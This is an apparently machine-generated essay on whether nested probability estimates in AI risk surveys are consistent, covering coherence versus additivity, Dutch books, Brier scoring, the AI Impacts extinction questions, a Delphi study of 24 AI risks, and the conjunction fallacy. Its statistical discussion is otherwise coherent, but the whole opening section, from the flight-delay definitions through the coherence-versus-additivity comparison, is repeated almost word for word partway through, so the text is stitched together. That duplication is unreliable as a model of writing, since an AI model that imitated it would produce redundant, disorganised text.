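# Reconciling nested probability estimates in AI risk forecasts

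## What makes a set of nested probability estimates consistent?

Two probability estimates are nested when one concerns a general event and the other a more specific version of it, such as the chance that a flight leaves late and the chance that it leaves late because of the weather. Probability theory limits how the two numbers can relate. Surveys about AI risk contain many such pairs, for instance the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the chance that it does so by one particular route, and some published answers break these limits. Statisticians who forecast tourism or retail demand have a related problem, because their separate forecasts for regions seldom add up to their separate forecast for the country. Over several decades they have developed methods, known as hierarchical forecast reconciliation, that adjust such forecasts to make them consistent. Whether those methods can fix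 the AI estimates depends first on what it means for probabilities to be consistent.

### Parents, children and partitions

An event is something that either happens or does not, defined clearly enough that we can tell afterwards which occurred. For example, a flight tomorrow morning might count as late if it leaves more than 15 minutes after its scheduled time. "The flight leaves late" is an event, and "the flight leaves late because of weather" is another. The second cannot happen unless the first does, so the two are nested, with the first as the parent and the second as its child. Nesting depends more on how the events are defined than on their shared topic. If the weather event counted any delay over 5 minutes, a 10-minute delay for fog would satisfy it without making the flight late under the general definition, and the two events would no longer be nested.

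A child is never more probable than its parent. If weather delays the flight, the flight leaves late, so if the parent (leaving late) has a 20% chance, the child (a weather delay) has at most a 20% chance. The child's probability equals the parent's probability times the probability of the child given the parent, and that last factor cannot exceed 1. If weather causes half of all late departures, the child has a 20% × 50% = 10% chance. The 50% is a conditional probability, and it can exceed the parent's 20% without inconsistency.

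When a parent has several children, its probability depends partly on how much they overlap. Suppose weather has a 10% chance of delaying the flight, a technical fault has an 8% chance, and nothing else ever delays it. Adding the two gives 18%, but this counts mornings with both a storm and a fault twice, so the chance of any delay is 18% minus the chance of both together. If faults happen only on stormy mornings, the chance of a delay is 10%, the larger of the two children. If the two never coincide, it is 18%, and if they are independent, it is 17.2%. Without information about the overlap, the parent could be anywhere from 10% to 18%. If the children's probabilities sum to more than 100%, as 70% and 60% do, the upper limit is 100%. In general, when children that may overlap cover every way the parent can happen, the parent's probability is at least that of the largest child and at most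 the sum of the children or 100%, whichever is smaller.

A parent's probability must equal the sum of its children's probabilities only when the children form a partition, meaning that they never overlap and together cover every way the parent can happen. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses rain as an example. Every rainy day is either "warm and rainy" or "cold and rainy", and no day is both, so the probabilities of the two must sum to the probability of rain. Causes of delay can overlap, but a forecaster can make a partition out of them by splitting them into "weather alone", "fault alone" and "both", or by assigning each delay to one main cause.

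Lists of causes also tend to be incomplete. A flight may be delayed because the crew turns up late or air traffic control holds it. The probability of a delay from weather or faults is then only a lower bound on the parent probability. To make the list a partition, someone must add a category for any other cause and give it its own probability.

| How the children relate to the parent | What must hold | With weather at 10% and faults at 8%, the chance of any delay is |
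|---|---|---|
| They may overlap, and the list is incomplete | Parent at least the largest child | at least 10% |
| They may overlap, and they cover the parent | Parent between the largest child and the smaller of 1 and the sum | 10% to 18% |
| They never overlap, and the list is incomplete | Parent at least the sum | at least 18% |
| Partition | Parent equals the sum | exactly 18% |

### One word for two properties

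Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, call a list of estimates coherent when at least one probability distribution agrees with every number on it. In the flight example, a probability distribution divides 100% among three outcomes: the flight leaves on time, leaves late because of weather, or leaves late for another reason. Estimates of 20% for any delay and 10% for a weather delay are coherent because a distribution of 80%, 10% and 10% matches both. Estimates of 20% for any delay and 30% for a weather delay are incoherent because non-weather delays would need a probability of minus 10% to bring the total for delays down to 20%, and probabilities can't be negative.

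The term "coherence" in this sense goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) traces it to his 1931 memoir, where he made coherence the only requirement on a person's probabilities. He also showed there that, over a finite collection of events, the coherent assessments are exactly those that extend to a probability.

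Work on forecast reconciliation uses "coherent" in a different sense from de Finetti's. In *Forecast Reconciliation*, a 2023 review by Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, forecasts are coherent when they respect the constraints that link the series, usually that lower levels sum to higher ones. OTexts' *11.2 Single level approaches*, part of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives the standard illustration, in which a model forecasts tourist trips for each Australian state and, separately, for the whole country, and the national forecast differs from the sum of the states. *A Bayesian Model for Forecasting Hierarchically Structured Time Series* (2017) uses the more descriptive phrase "aggregate consistent". Forecasts whose parts sum exactly to the whole can be called "additive", which leaves "coherent" for de Finetti's meaning.

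Coherence and additivity do not imply each other. Estimates of 10% for weather, 8% for faults and 15% for any delay are coherent if the causes can overlap, but they are not additive. Forecasts of 0.7 million trips to one region, 0.6 million to another and 1.3 million to the two combined are additive and sensible, but the same three figures cannot all be probabilities, because 1.3 is greater than 1. The two properties coincide only for a partition whose estimates all lie between 0 and 1. I suspect most of the confusion between the two literatures comes from that case, because it is the one both tend to illustrate.

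## What makes a set of nested probability estimates consistent?

Two probability estimates are nested when one concerns a general event and the other a more specific version of it, such as a flight leaving late and a flight leaving late because of the weather. Probability theory limits how the two numbers can relate. Surveys about AI risk contain many such pairs, for instance the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the chance that it does so by one particular route, and some published answers break these limits. Statisticians who forecast tourism or retail demand have a related problem, because their regional forecasts may not add up to their separate forecast for the country. Over several decades they have developed methods, called hierarchical forecast reconciliation, that adjust such forecasts until they are consistent. Whether these methods can repair the AI estimates depends first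 on what consistency means for probabilities.

### Parents, children and partitions

An event is something that either happens or does not, defined clearly enough to tell afterwards whether it happened. Suppose a flight tomorrow counts as late if it leaves more than 15 minutes after its scheduled time. "The flight leaves late" is an event, and so is "the flight leaves late because of weather." The second cannot happen unless the first does, so the two are nested, with the first as the parent and the second as its child. This relationship depends on the exact definitions. If the weather event included any delay over five minutes, a ten-minute hold for fog would count as a weather delay but not as a late departure, and the two events would no longer nest.

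A child is never more probable than its parent. Every way for weather to hold up the flight is also a way for the flight to leave late, so if the parent has a 20% chance, the child has at most 20%. The same limit follows from multiplication, because the chance of the child is the chance of the parent times the chance of the child given the parent, and that last factor cannot exceed 1. If weather causes half of all late departures, the child has a chance of 20% × 50% = 10%. The 50% is a conditional probability, so it can exceed the parent's 20% without inconsistency.

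When a parent has several children, its probability also depends on how much they overlap. Suppose weather has a 10% chance of delaying the flight, a technical fault has an 8% chance, and nothing else ever delays it. Adding the two gives 18%, but that counts mornings with both a storm and a fault twice, so the chance of any delay is 18% minus the chance of both together. If faults occur only on stormy mornings, the answer is 10%, the larger of the two children. If the two never coincide, it is 18%, and if they are independent, it is 17.2%. Without knowing the overlap, we can only say that the parent lies between 10% and 18%. If the children's probabilities sum to more than 100%, as 70% and 60% do, the upper limit is 100%. So when overlapping children cover the parent, its probability lies between that of the largest child and the smaller of 100% and their sum.

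A parent's probability must equal the sum of its children's probabilities only if the children form a partition, meaning that they never overlap and together cover every way the parent can happen. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) give the example of a rainy day, which is either warm or cold but never both, so the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must sum to the probability of rain. Causes of delay can overlap, but a forecaster can make a partition out of them by splitting them into "weather alone", "fault alone" and "both", or by assigning each delay to one main cause.

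A list of causes may also be incomplete. A crew may turn up late, or air traffic control may hold the flight, so the probabilities for weather and faults give only a lower bound on the parent's probability. The list becomes a partition only when it includes a category for any other cause, with its own probability.

| How the children relate to the parent | What must hold | With weather at 10% and faults at 8%, the chance of any delay is |
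|---|---|---|
| They may overlap, and the list is incomplete | Parent at least the largest child | at least 10% |
| They may overlap, and they cover the parent | Parent between the largest child and the smaller of 1 and the sum | 10% to 18% |
| They never overlap, and the list is incomplete | Parent at least the sum | at least 18% |
| Partition | Parent equals the sum | exactly 18% |

### One word for two properties

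Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, call a list of estimates coherent when at least one probability distribution agrees with every number on it. In the flight example, the plane can leave on time, leave late because of weather, or leave late for another reason. A probability distribution divides 100% among these three outcomes. Estimates of 20% for any delay and 10% for a weather delay are coherent, because they match a distribution of 80% for leaving on time, 10% for a weather delay and 10% for a delay with another cause. Estimates of 20% for any delay and 30% for a weather delay are incoherent, because delays with other causes would need a probability of minus 10% to bring the total for delays down to 20%, and probabilities can't be negative.

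The term "coherence" in this sense goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) traces the theory to a 1931 memoir in which he made coherence the only requirement on a person's probabilities and showed that an assessment over a finite collection of events is coherent exactly when it extends to a probability.

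People who reconcile forecasts use "coherent" differently. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, calls forecasts coherent when they respect the constraints that link the series, usually that lower levels sum to higher ones. *11.2 Single level approaches*, part of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook on OTexts, gives a typical example of forecasts that don't: a model forecasts tourist trips for each Australian state and, separately, for the whole country, and the national forecast differs from the sum of the states. *A Bayesian Model for Forecasting Hierarchically Structured Time Series* (2017) more descriptively calls forecasts that do add up "aggregate consistent". "Additive" is shorter and leaves "coherent" free for de Finetti's meaning.

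Estimates can be coherent without being additive, and additive without being coherent. Estimates of 10% for a weather delay, 8% for a delay from faults and 15% for any delay are coherent if the causes can overlap, but they are not additive, because 10% and 8% sum to 18%. Forecasts of 0.7 million trips to one region, 0.6 million to another and 1.3 million to the two together are sensible and additive, but the same three figures cannot be probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 1. For a partition whose estimates all lie between 0 and 1, the estimates are coherent exactly when they are additive.

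Probability theory requires the probabilities of the events in a partition to add up to the probability of the parent event, regardless of reporting conventions. The probability of an event is the average of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and averages always add. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* questions additivity, which the field treats as self-evident, because the best single-number forecast depends on how one measures error. A forecaster who wants to minimize absolute error should report a median, and medians need not add. For example, if seven causes of delay never overlap and each has a 10% chance, the best yes-or-no guess for each cause is "no". But the chances add up to 70%, so the best guess for the parent is "yes".

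### Betting against an incoherent pair

De Finetti tested coherence with bets. Suppose a traveller gives a 20% chance to any delay and a 30% chance to a weather delay, and is equally willing to buy or sell tickets at matching prices. A ticket that pays $1 if the flight leaves late is 20 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if weather makes it late is 30 cents. A trader sells the traveller the weather ticket and buys the any-delay ticket from them.

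| What happens | Weather ticket, bought for $0.30 | Any-delay ticket, sold for $0.20 | Traveller's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight leaves on time | −$0.30 | +$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| It leaves late, but not because of weather | −$0.30 | −$0.80 | −$1.10 |
| It leaves late because of weather | +$0.70 | −$0.80 | −$0.10 |

The traveller loses at least ten cents whatever happens, and the trader needs no view about the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the traveller's position a sure loss. The same thing can happen when an event is divided into mutually exclusive cases whose prices don't add up to the price of the whole. If the traveller prices any delay at 20 cents, a weather delay at 10 and a delay from any other cause at 5, the trader sells them the first ticket and buys the other two, and the traveller loses five cents in every case. According to the Stanford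 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that no set of bets at coherent prices, meaning prices that obey the probability axioms, guarantees a loss to either side, though the result needs some care about which bets count.

This is weak as a practical warning. The same entry lists the obvious replies: a person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever trader, and a trader who took the opposite side of both bets would hand the traveller a sure gain. Someone filling in a survey about AI does not trade on the answers. But the traveller has still valued one thing in two incompatible ways. The any-delay ticket pays out whenever the weather ticket does, and sometimes when it does not, yet the traveller priced it lower. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* makes the point without money. A person who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q"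 has made a mistake in logic, and believing P more strongly than "P or Q" looks like much the same mistake. If P is a weather delay and Q is a delay from any other cause, this is the mistake of giving a child a higher probability than its parent.

### Scoring the estimates

Elicitation is the procedure for asking people or models for probabilities, including the wording and order of the questions and the form of the answer. Forecasters call the numbers first given base forecasts. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) defines reconciliation as a later step that adjusts base forecasts, however they were produced, to meet constraints given from outside. The traveller's 20% and 30% are base forecasts, and they miss the constraint by ten percentage points.

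The most common way to grade probabilities once the outcome is known is the score that Brier proposed in 1950. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared gaps between these values and the stated probabilities. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% for any delay and 10% for a weather delay scores 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 if the flight leaves on time and 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45 if weather delays it. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, averages the squared gaps instead of summing them, which changes the size of the scores but not their ranking when the list of events is fixed.

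Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes the penalty a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they really hold. Predd and colleagues work through the case of a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance. Reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while reporting 65% raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty is the plain gap instead, reporting 60% gives 0.48 and reporting 65% gives 0.47, so the plain gap is improper. It would also encourage forecasters to understate rare dangers. A forecaster who believes in a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero. Under the squared gap, reporting 10% has the lower expected penalty, at 0.09 compared with 0.10 for zero.

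Authors define "proper" slightly differently. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) calls a scoring rule proper if no other answer has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a higher one. The Brier score is strictly proper. In addition, for any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set gets a better Brier score however events turn out.

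### Coherent estimates can still be wrong

A respondent who puts every danger at 0% has given coherent answers. No event is rated more likely than the broader event that contains it, the probabilities in each partition sum correctly, and no trader could guarantee the respondent a loss by betting against these estimates. But if one of the dangers occurs, each estimate for an event that happened receives a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

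An incoherent set of estimates can easily be closer to the truth than a coherent one. Suppose the flight's real chances are 25% for any delay and 20% for a weather delay. The expected Brier score of a pair of estimates is the squared distance between the estimates and the real chances, plus a fixed amount due to the uncertainty of the events themselves. The traveller's incoherent estimates, 20% for any delay and 30% for a weather delay, add 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125 to that fixed amount. Estimates of zero for both are coherent but add 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.1025, about eight times as much.

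The rule for a single child is also a lenient test, because someone who picked both numbers at random between 0 and 1 would pass half the time. The rule for a partition is stricter, but one equation linking a parent and two children still leaves two of the three numbers free.

Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, show how far apart consistent sets of estimates can be. In their example, two shops expect to sell 40 and 60 units, and management announces that the total will be 85. Hu and Kang adjust the shop figures to sum to exactly 85 in six ways, each defensible for some purpose. The first shop's adjusted figure ranges from 27.51 to 51.11. If the shops stock the adjusted amounts, the expected cost of shortages and leftovers ranges from 91.11 for the best of the six to 146.98 for the worst, which is 61.3% more.

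## Where do AI risk estimates put a part above its whole?

The clearest case is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts asks machine learning researchers about the future of their field. In 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences took part, and in 2023, 2,778 who had published in six venues did. In both years, the typical answer was higher for human extinction through loss of control over AI than for extinction from AI in general.

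### The two extinction questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wordings. In one version, which I will call the general question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or an equally lasting and severe loss of power by humanity. Another version, the control question, kept the outcome but changed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". On a plain reading, the control question covers part of what the general question covers, since nobody can lose control of advanced AI systems unless AI advances far enough to produce them. In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which was the general question plus the words "within the next 100 years".

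| Question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 | 5% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 | 10% |
| General, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |

No respondent saw more than one version, so the conflict is between groups, and nobody was observed contradicting themselves on these questions. It still needs explaining, because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, which makes each group a sample of the same population. If every researcher in that population would give the control question a probability no higher than the general one, the population's mean and median for the control question could not be higher either. If they are higher, some researchers would have contradicted themselves had they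 answered both questions as they would answer each alone, or they did not read the questions as parent and child. It is also possible that the population's mean and median are not higher for the control question, and the samples differ by chance.

The 100-year version raises no such difficulty. Extinction within 100 years is part of extinction at any time, and its mean is lower (14.4% against 16.2%) while its median is the same. Either the 100-year question or the control question could have the higher probability, because humans might lose control of AI after 100 years, and AI might cause extinction sooner by another route, for instance if someone used it to design a virus.

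### Is the gap an accident of sampling?

AI Impacts noticed the problem at once. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the control figure "weirdly more" than the general one and suggested this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. The 2023 data support this account of the medians. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 47% of those who saw the general question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who saw the control question. The median doubles because the first share is just under half and the second just over. The shares differ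 by only four percentage points, and samples of this size would produce a gap that large fairly often by chance.

Means have no such divide, so they make a better test. The calculation below uses the published means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The standard error of a gap between two means measures how far the gap typically falls from its true value because of chance in sampling. For 2022 it is √(22.1²/149 + 26.2²/162), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the observed gap of 4.8 points is about 1.75 standard errors. For 2023 the larger samples reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points, and the observed gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors.

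Coherence requires that the true mean for the control question be no higher than the other true mean. If the two were equal, chance alone would put the control question ahead by this much about 4% of the time in 2022 and about 0.4% in 2023. The 2022 result is suggestive at best, especially since people noticed the pair because it looked odd. The 2023 result deserves more weight, because by then the direction of the gap was known and a much larger survey found it again. The two years are not quite independent, since some researchers may have answered both times.

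The spread of the answers also suggests that the difference between the two questions reflects more than a few people on either side of 10%. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for the general question and 29 for the control question. The bottom of the middle half cannot be above the median, which was 5% for the general question, so the top was at most 5 + 19 = 24%. For the control question, the top was at least 29%, since no answer can be below zero. The most worried quarter of each group therefore starts at least 5 points higher for the control question.

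So Grace's explanation accounts for the doubling of the median but probably not for the whole gap. The doubling also overstates the problem, because the 2023 respondents' mean estimate for the part was only about a fifth higher than their mean estimate for the whole.

### Does loss of control fall inside "AI advances"?

All of this assumes that respondents took the control question to describe a special case of the general one. AI Impacts takes it that way. Its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey calls one of the wordings "a more specific version of the problem". Relying on this nesting, the *FAQ* argues that if some researchers put at least 5% on extinction ever, others at least 5% on extinction within 100 years, and others at least 5% on extinction from the more specific problem, then the group as a whole puts at least 5% on extinction from AI. The reasoning is sound, but applied to the 10%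 median for the control question, it would also imply a median of at least 10% for the general question, where the median answer was 5%.

Respondents may have read the control question as a conditional one, about how likely extinction is if humans turn out to be unable to control advanced AI. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 10% to the question as written. A hurried respondent might answer 20%, which is correct for the conditional question and can exceed the general probability without inconsistency. The phrase "future advanced AI systems" may encourage a milder form of this misreading, since it seems to imply that such systems will exist.

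The word "causing" can be read another way. A respondent may count "AI advances" as the cause only when the technology itself does the damage, and may blame a loss of control on the humans who built and deployed it. The two questions then describe different events, neither of which includes the other. This reading seems less natural to me than the conditional one, but we cannot tell from the published averages how many people adopted either. The average answers conflict if the questions mean what AI Impacts intended.

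### A wider gap within the same survey

Another comparison gets less attention and is harder to explain by sampling, because the same people answered both questions. Every participant received one of the three extinction questions and a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that it would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category seems to include the outcomes in the extinction questions, since it gives extinction as an example and allows for other disasters.

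In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the mean for extinction or severe disempowerment was about 16.6%, averaged over the three versions of the question and weighted by the number of respondents. The medians don't show this gap, because "extremely bad" had a median of 5%, the same as two of the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues therefore describe the answers as close, and suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes is for extinction or something like it.

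If everyone had kept their extinction answer at or below their "extremely bad" answer, the averages would be in the same order. They are not, so some people must have given extinction the higher probability. Allowing for people who skipped one of the questions, the published figures imply that at least 4% of those who answered both gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than "extremely bad" outcomes. The real share is probably much larger, because this minimum assumes that each of them put "extremely bad" outcomes near 0% and extinction or disempowerment near 100%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised responses, which would allow an exact count.

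A respondent could defend such answers. They might think that humanity could permanently lose its power and still live well under benevolent machines, which would be disempowerment without an extremely bad outcome. AI might also cause extinction before it reached the level that the long-run question assumes. But to reconcile the averages, many respondents would have to think extinction more likely without high-level machine intelligence than with it, or regard severe disempowerment as tolerable. I doubt that either view is common enough to explain a gap of more than seven points. The answer formats also differed. One question had five boxes that had to add up to 100% and the other had a single blank, and people often answer these two formats differently.

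The survey's forecasts of dates contain a similar conflict. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The task event is then the child, and its probability by any given year should be no higher than that of the occupation event. In 2023, however, the combined forecast reached 50% by 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations.

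Grace and colleagues report a gap of more than sixty years in each of 2016, 2022 and 2023. They call it surprising and say they do not know the cause. Respondents were told to answer the question about tasks assuming that science would continue without major disruption, so that forecast is conditional. The question about occupations came after questions about several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Either difference could explain part of the gap, though the gap is so large that they may not explain all of it.

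When respondents gave both estimates in a nested pair within one question, the medians were in the right order. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance of one within thirty years. That pair would be hard to get the wrong way round, so it is only weak evidence that asking for both estimates together helps respondents keep them consistent.

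AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, which could have tested the extinction questions a third time. The October 2025 FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon", and they do not appear to have been published since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard, still used the 2023 figures for comparison in March 2026. The evidence for a real inconsistency between the general and control questions therefore comes from two surveys, and only the later one is large.

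### Twenty-four risks that sum to more than 100%

Large probabilities for many separate dangers are not necessarily the same mistake, even if they look like it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy.

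The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. It put "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons development that could cause mass harm, at 21.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks were at 21.0%, the centralisation of power at 18.0%, competition between developers at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%. Those five add up to 89.9%. Counting 10% for each of the other 13 risks that reached that level, and 5% for each of the remaining six, brings the total to about 250%, and the true total is higher.

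This is not a contradiction, because the risks are not mutually exclusive. As Saeri and colleagues point out, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Even where two risks are clearly distinct, both could cause a catastrophe in the same five years. The experts also gave no probability for the parent event, that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from their results that this probability is high, because they did not assess it and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

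Since the risks may overlap and their sum exceeds 100%, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%. It would be 21.5% if every other catastrophe occurred only in futures where dangerous capabilities also caused one, and 100% if the catastrophes were spread out so that every possible future contained at least one.

If the risks were independent, the answer would be close to the top of that range. With the same cautious figures for the risks whose exact values are not listed above, the chance that at least one of the 24 causes a catastrophe would be about 93%. Positive correlation would lower this, perhaps by a lot, since a breakdown in regulation or a race between developers could make many of the risks worse at once. A high figure would also be less dramatic than it sounds, because a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe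 here. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

Another complication in treating the 24 figures as a single set of beliefs is that the study's panel changed from risk to risk, from 34 experts on environmental harm to 163 on the lack of transparency in AI systems. When the same people answer every question and each of them is coherent, their average answers are coherent too. But averages from different panels can conflict even if every member is coherent, as the two groups' answers in the AI Impacts survey might have done by chance. The published figures show no such conflict, but asking a new panel later for the chance of at least one catastrophe could create one.

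### Disagreement and alternatives

Forecasters can also disagree widely without anyone being incoherent. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues quote medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest. All four are answers to the same question, so at most one can be right, but each could belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

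The tournament figures are also coherent with the Delphi results. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI catastrophes by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below their own panel's figures. The tournaments used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths where the Delphi study required one million. A disaster that kills 800 million people also kills more than one million, so the stricter event should have the lower probability. Coherence doesn't determine how much lower, and the size of the difference is probably due as much to who answered as to the definitions.

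Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set up the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, to follow expert views on AI's capabilities and effects. The panel provides estimates for alternative scenarios rather than nested events. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. That leaves 49% for the moderate scenario between them, so the three can form a partition. One reader argues that the summary misreports what the experts were answering. If so, the percentages may not be probabilities of the scenarios, and we couldn't judge whether the experts' beliefs are coherent from the fact that they add up to 100%.

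## Why do people and panels give a part more than its whole?

A published estimate for a child can exceed the estimate for its parent because respondents judged the specific event more probable than the general one. The same conflict may appear even when each respondent's beliefs are coherent, if a researcher took the two figures from different people or summarised them in a way that does not preserve coherence. In that case, the respondents have no inconsistency to correct.

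### Adding a cause can make an outcome seem likelier

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated it with a sketch of a fictional woman named Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Without the sketch, almost everyone got the order right. People seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

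The same paper includes forecasting questions that are much more like those in the AI surveys. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked people for the probability of various events in 1983. One group judged an outcome by itself, and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. A question about a flood went to 245 students, and one about diplomatic relations went to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

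| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

These are geometric means, which dampen the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability of the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have led to a break, and that high conditional probability raises the estimate for both events together.

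AI Impacts' general and control questions have the same structure. The gap of about a fifth between their means is smaller than any in the table, though the averages are of different kinds. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause or motive raises estimates most when it is plausible but does not come to mind unprompted. They suspected that the oil effect was fairly small because a big drop in consumption already makes people think of prices. Many AI researchers probably think of losing control as soon as they read about AI causing extinction, so mentioning it would raise their estimates only a little.

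Narrowing an event does not always cause the error. When 96 students ranked possible results for a runner by likelihood, none put a mile under 4:00 above a mile under 4:06, but 76% put "a fast second half and a mile under four minutes" above one of its two components. A tighter numerical limit narrows an event more obviously than an added detail does. That may be why the AI survey's "within 100 years" version came out in the right order.

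Expertise does little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, for example after a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller.

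### Did respondents mean something else?

Misreading does not fully explain the Linda result. People may take "bank teller", next to "feminist bank teller", to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answers sensible. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had 119 other students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to contrast the two, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they changed the general statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group made the error. Of 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 confirmed that they had taken each symptom as one among possibly several. Misreading is even less likely when separate groups judge the two statements, since nobody sees the contrast, and those tests produced much the same rankings.

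The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a deeper criticism, which Zwick and Rapoport (2005) summarise in *Experimental Business Research*. He argues that the mental shortcuts in these explanations are not precise models of thinking, that the standard of rationality is too narrow, and that some errors shrink or vanish when researchers present the statistics differently. Other critics add that the mathematical meaning of "probable" is only one of several in everyday use.

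Tversky and Kahneman answered the objection about the word "probable" with a test that didn't use it. They asked 260 students to pick a sequence of colours, which would win $25 if it appeared in successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Among the students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

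Tversky and Kahneman's own data, though, support Gigerenzer on the effect of presentation. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. With this wording, 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Human extinction offers no similar set of cases to count, so AI risk surveys resemble the harder, percentage version.

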